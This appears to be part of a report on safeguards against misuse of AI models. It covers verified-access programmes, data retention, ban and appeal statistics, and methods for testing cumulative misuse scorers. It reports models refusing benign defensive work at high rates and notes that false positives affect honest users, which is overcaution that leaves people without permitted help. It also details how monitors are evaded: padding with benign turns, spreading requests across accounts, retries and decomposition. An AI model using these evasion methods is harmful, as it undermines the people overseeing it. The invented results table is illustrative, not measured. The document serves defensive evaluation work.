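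Professionals have reason to want such programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI says individuals applying for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, and that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes a government document. Only organisations can apply for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

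OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for clear, objective access criteria such as identity verification, and says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." The programme doesn't yet fully meet that standard, because OpenAI also considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. Both criteria require judgement and may favour established organisations.

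Access is narrower in biology. OpenAI's programme admits vetted organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of researchers from life science organisations, while Fable 5 passed most other people's biology and chemistry questions to the older model. An independent researcher or a student may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for it.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a test exploit to show that a software flaw is real. With the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Honest defenders who can't or won't verify themselves are limited to the lower rates.

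These results do not describe what Blue members can do now, because by late 2026 OpenAI had limited reduced refusals on Astra to Daybreak Red. Blue members got reduced refusals only on some other models. The tests also measured only whether the model completes defensive work and did not check whether the application process keeps attackers out.

### Developers' policies and the figures behind them

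Both companies require users to give up some privacy to access their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and replies on its Fable and Mythos models to be kept for at least 30 days, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored data by default. When Anthropic announced the rule in June 2026, it promised to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. A scorer that needs the original text can therefore look back only 30 days, unless Anthropic keeps the text longer for an investigation.

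The rule now has exceptions. Eligible businesses can temporarily use Fable without this retention, though Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on their traffic. Anthropic is also introducing a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that this system can protect privacy as effectively as keeping no data, while still letting Anthropic police malicious use. The claim describes the system's design and includes no measurement of how much misuse it catches.

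OpenAI's verified access does not exempt users from data retention either. In April 2026, OpenAI said that its more permissive models might come with limits on uses it can't see, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose. Businesses that serve many people through one OpenAI account can give OpenAI an identifier for each end user, which lets it act against one person without cutting off the business's other customers.

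OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggests that stricter safeguards also block more benign requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. These per-request rates do not show how many honest accounts OpenAI restricts or suspends.

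Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%.

Neither percentage is a false positive rate. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds for bans that have nothing to do with harmful projects, such as opening an account from an unsupported location. Many banned users never appeal, either because they broke the rules or because they gave up. If Anthropic made mistakes as often among them as among those who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. If everyone it wrongly banned appealed and won, the number is 42,000. Anthropic could narrow this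 range by reviewing a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, and publishing the results separately for each ground.

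## Testing a scorer against users who adapt

Figures on bans and appeals cover only the people a service noticed. To find out how many attackers it misses, the service has to attack its own scorer and keep adapting the attacks to what the scorer does. Earlier stateful defences, built for image classifiers, were mostly tested against attacks that didn't adapt.

### The precedent from image classifiers

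An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it slightly, but finding the right alteration usually takes many queries with nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this search from the history of queries, and argued that keeping such a history gives the defender a new advantage. The paper on a later system, Blacklight, reported that none of the attacks in its tests succeeded.

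*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested Blacklight and three similar defences with attacks that adapted to each defence's decisions. Attack success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% of images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper bounds on detection for a broad class of these defences. It notes that designers usually handpick the similarity measure and the threshold because these work well in experiments.

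Those defences looked for near-copies, whereas the parts of a decomposition attack differ from one another, so the gap between fixed and adaptive tests probably carries over to cumulative scorers but the exact numbers don't. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in twelve defences for language models. The original tests of most of them showed attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None was a cumulative scorer, but several were the kind of classifier that a cumulative scorer uses to score each turn.

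### The procedure

A useful test changes one thing at a time, so that a failure points to a cause.

1. Fix every threshold on separate data. Split the data by task, so that no variant of a calibration attack turns up in the test.
2. Replay the same attacks with more and more benign turns. Put these turns before the suspicious ones in some runs and between them in others.
3. Keep the number of benign turns constant and change their content, first to unrelated topics and then to harmless questions about the attack's own subject.
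4. Spread the same requests over several sessions in one account, then over several accounts.
5. Let the attacker retry refused requests a stated number of times.
6. Run matched controls through all these conditions, because honest people also change topics, open new chats and rephrase questions.
7. Report every result at the original thresholds, including the results that miss the target.

Choosing a threshold on the test data can make a scorer look considerably better than it is. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), doing so raised the share of attacks that monitors first flagged at the right time by about 12 percentage points on average, though it hardly changed recall. A threshold chosen on separate data may still not work elsewhere. Sun and colleagues set thresholds to block at most 1% of matched controls, then tried the policies on unfamiliar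 families of tasks. The policy with a running summary blocked nearly two-thirds of the controls, and two others blocked 4.56% and 19.04%. The researchers reported these overruns without adjusting the thresholds.

Testing at a single level of padding shows little about where a scorer breaks. In one version of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues put a benign request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, and recall fell by only one to five percentage points. That padding is very light, and many of the rules described earlier would also withstand it. The position of the benign turns matters too, because a benign opening lowers an average but does not affect a CUSUM.

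The content of the benign turns needs its own test because, in the search experiment by Liao and colleagues, a few closely related queries did more damage than a much larger number of unrelated ones.

When the test spreads attacks across accounts, how it assigns honest requests to accounts also matters, because scoring is much easier when customers are recognisable. Sun and colleagues therefore replayed the honest requests under four arrangements, ranging from a fresh account for every project to one long-lived account for each capability.

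They also allowed one, two or five attempts at each request, and counted every retry, padding request and account the attacker used. On the unfamiliar tasks, one policy let 38% of attacks succeed with one attempt, 52% with two and 68% with five, even though it blocked 16% of matched controls. An attacker who learns from refusals should also have separate practice data. In this study, the attacker practised on 20 task families that appeared in neither the calibration data nor the final test, and then had to stick with one strategy.

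### An invented result

Suppose a service verifies its users' identities and scores everything from one person together, across accounts. Before each reply, a language model reads that person's last 30 prompts, including the new one, and refuses if they seem to form a harmful project. The service tests this scorer on attacks that each need four answers. Except where marked in the table, the attacker has one attempt at each.

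| Condition | Recall | Attack success rate | Honest users flagged per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, no added turns | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2 benign turns between questions | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 8 benign turns between questions | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 benign turns between questions | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 30 benign turns between questions | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 5 turns on unrelated topics between questions | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
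| 5 turns on closely related topics between questions | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Four sessions | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Four accounts, one verified person | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Up to five attempts at each question | 98% | 14% | 0.1% |

The scorer looks excellent on the fixed test set, and most of the changes barely affect it. Recall collapses when the number of benign turns between consecutive questions rises from eight to ten. With eight, the four questions span 28 prompts, so the language model can process them together. With ten, they span 34, and the model never receives more than three at once. With 30, it receives each question without the others.

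The fault is therefore probably in the memory. The language model handled mixed topics when all four questions were in the window, and spreading the work over sessions and accounts made no difference, so the unit of accumulation was adequate for this test. The service can check by replaying the padded attacks with a window of 100 prompts, enough to hold even the most widely spaced questions. If recall stays low, the model has trouble with long records and a larger window won't be enough. Because the service will have used these attacks to choose a design, it needs new ones to measure how well the design works.

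Other faults would produce different patterns. A steady decline with every added benign turn suggests an average or a decaying sum. If problems appear only with closely related topics, the model is probably failing to distinguish different purposes within one subject. A drop that appears only when the work moves to other accounts comes from the unit over which the score accumulates. If many attacks fail at first but succeed on a retry, the service may be scoring each rewording from scratch.

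The last row of the table also shows why a report needs both recall and attack success rate. The two add up to more than 100% because some attacks succeeded after the scorer had flagged an earlier attempt.

### What to report

A report on a scorer should give:

- the unit of accumulation, and the evidence that ties requests to it
- recall and attack success rate for each condition and number of attempts
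- the false positive rate per account over a stated period, with separate figures for matched controls and for people with long or specialised histories
- the number of turns before detection, and how many of the necessary answers the attacker had by then
- the computation and storage per request, and the delay for the slowest 1% of requests

Sun and colleagues add what the service does after a block, and what a retry or a fresh identity costs the attacker.

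A monitor can perform much worse when the timing of its flags counts. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for AI agents, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the user's overall goal. When allowed false positives on up to 10% of benign transcripts, most of their monitors caught 78% to 96% of decomposition attacks. But the first flag fell inside the window for only 14% to 50% of attacks, mainly because the monitors raised it too early.

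An early flag can still stop an attack, so not all early flags are failures. But many of the early flags the researchers inspected were on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and a monitor that reacts to such steps may also interrupt honest work. A report should therefore count early, timely and late flags separately. It should give little weight to a difference of one or two turns, because the labels for where the harm began are uncertain. When two AI models labelled 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

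The 10% allowance is also far too loose for most services. With a 2% allowance, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold for one of the language models.

Reporting how much computation a monitor uses can reveal that it is broken. In one run, a language model's reasoning sometimes used up its output allowance before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score whenever this happened. The monitor did no better than guessing. With the reasoning mode off, it ranked an attack above a benign transcript 97% of the time. The broken version used more than three times as many output tokens and produced only 10 distinct scores, compared with 303 for the working version. Pramod and colleagues recommend reporting the number of distinct scores, a check for this fault that takes almost no extra work.

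A large number of decisions can make results look more certain than they are. One test by Sun and colleagues included 1,275,392 decisions about matched controls, but these came from replaying 2,491 requests 512 times each. They based their margins of error on 19 groups of related tasks, which is a much better guide to how the results might vary with new tasks.

### How tests flatter a scorer

A scorer can also do well by detecting how the researchers built the test. All 11,393 matched controls in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues began with the same 162 characters, the start of a long passage of background text. None of the original attack requests began that way. Four of the policies used language models that read only the first 400 characters of a request, so they missed the actual question in almost every control.

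Several scorers appeared to rely on shared background text to tell attackers from honest users. A simple classifier that counts words and short strings of characters ranked attack requests above matched controls 99.99% of the time. When the researchers removed the shared text, the figure fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. For the language model with a running summary, it fell from 99% to 53%.

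The main results still held because the attacker's role rotated between runs, so a request with the shared opening was an attack in one run and a control in the next. With this rotation, the word-based classifier blocked attack requests only 1.04 times as often as controls.

A word-based classifier takes so little compute that it can be run on any new benchmark before testing the real scorer. If it separates attacks from matched controls almost perfectly, evaluators should check which words it relies on, because the separation may come from who or what wrote the text. In the same benchmark, this classifier usually gave lower suspicion scores to requests written by the attacker's own model than to equivalent requests written by another model. Using the same mixture of human and AI writers for attacks and controls would reduce this problem.

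Attacks that researchers assemble from templates make a test easier in another way. Corll built most of his attacks from 5,529 sentences, all of which belong to four of the phrase categories that the scorer searches for. The test could therefore show whether the formula adds up matching phrases correctly, but not how often real attackers use such phrases. Corll tuned the formula on one part of the data and reported results once on another, which guards against overfitting to particular conversations but not to a template that both parts share.

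The benign test conversations can also be too easy. Corll used only real conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic, which probably removed some of the honest people most likely to set off a false alarm. A random sample of accounts has a similar weakness, because it contains few specialists. In the earlier example, security staff hold 1% of accounts and the scorer flags 5% of those, so a sample of 10,000 accounts would yield only five such false alarms to study. The service should sample such groups separately, and do the same for its longest histories.

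Pramod and colleagues include another kind of control, in which the transcript matches an attack until the AI agent refuses to continue. With most language models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A cumulative scorer might reasonably keep the refused request as evidence about the user, but it shouldn't record that the user received the answer.

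### Two months of attacks on the online monitor

Brown and colleagues ran the most extensive published test of a cross-account scorer, a two-month red-teaming exercise on their 2026 monitor, which clusters similar requests from different accounts. Six testers made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor, using 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Their white-box access let them see the monitor's scores and clusters, clear its memory and start again.

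The exercise tested whether the monitor could limit the help an attacker gets from a strong model. The testers worked on software exploitation tasks that GPT-5.2 could solve and the weaker model generally could not.

They found two main faults. Attacks were split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the closer review, so the monitor now checks several clusters. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false alarms. To reduce these, the monitor now removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious conversations to the second language model. The paper gives no before-and-after figures for either change, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

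The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. Testers reused variants of these jailbreaks under different user IDs, and the variants landed near one another, so the second model could compare several of them. More activity within a single conversation helped less, because the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

This advantage may be smaller outside the exercise. The testers averaged more than 80 attacks per user ID and worked on a limited set of tasks, so they had many chances to repeat themselves. A user who needs four answers and gets each one on the first attempt leaves far fewer attempts to compare.

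The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead the monitor. But Brown and colleagues say the problem remains unsolved, because good disguises and strong jailbreaks can still let an attacker complete part of an attack.

Automated attacks might not have found the same faults. On a selection of defences and scenarios tested by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. But the human testing was a competition with more than 500 participants, and few services can recruit that many for each new version of a scorer. A practical compromise is to run automated tests on every version and bring in human testers before a major release. Some of them should be new to the system, because testers who helped to fix one version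 may keep looking for the faults they already know.
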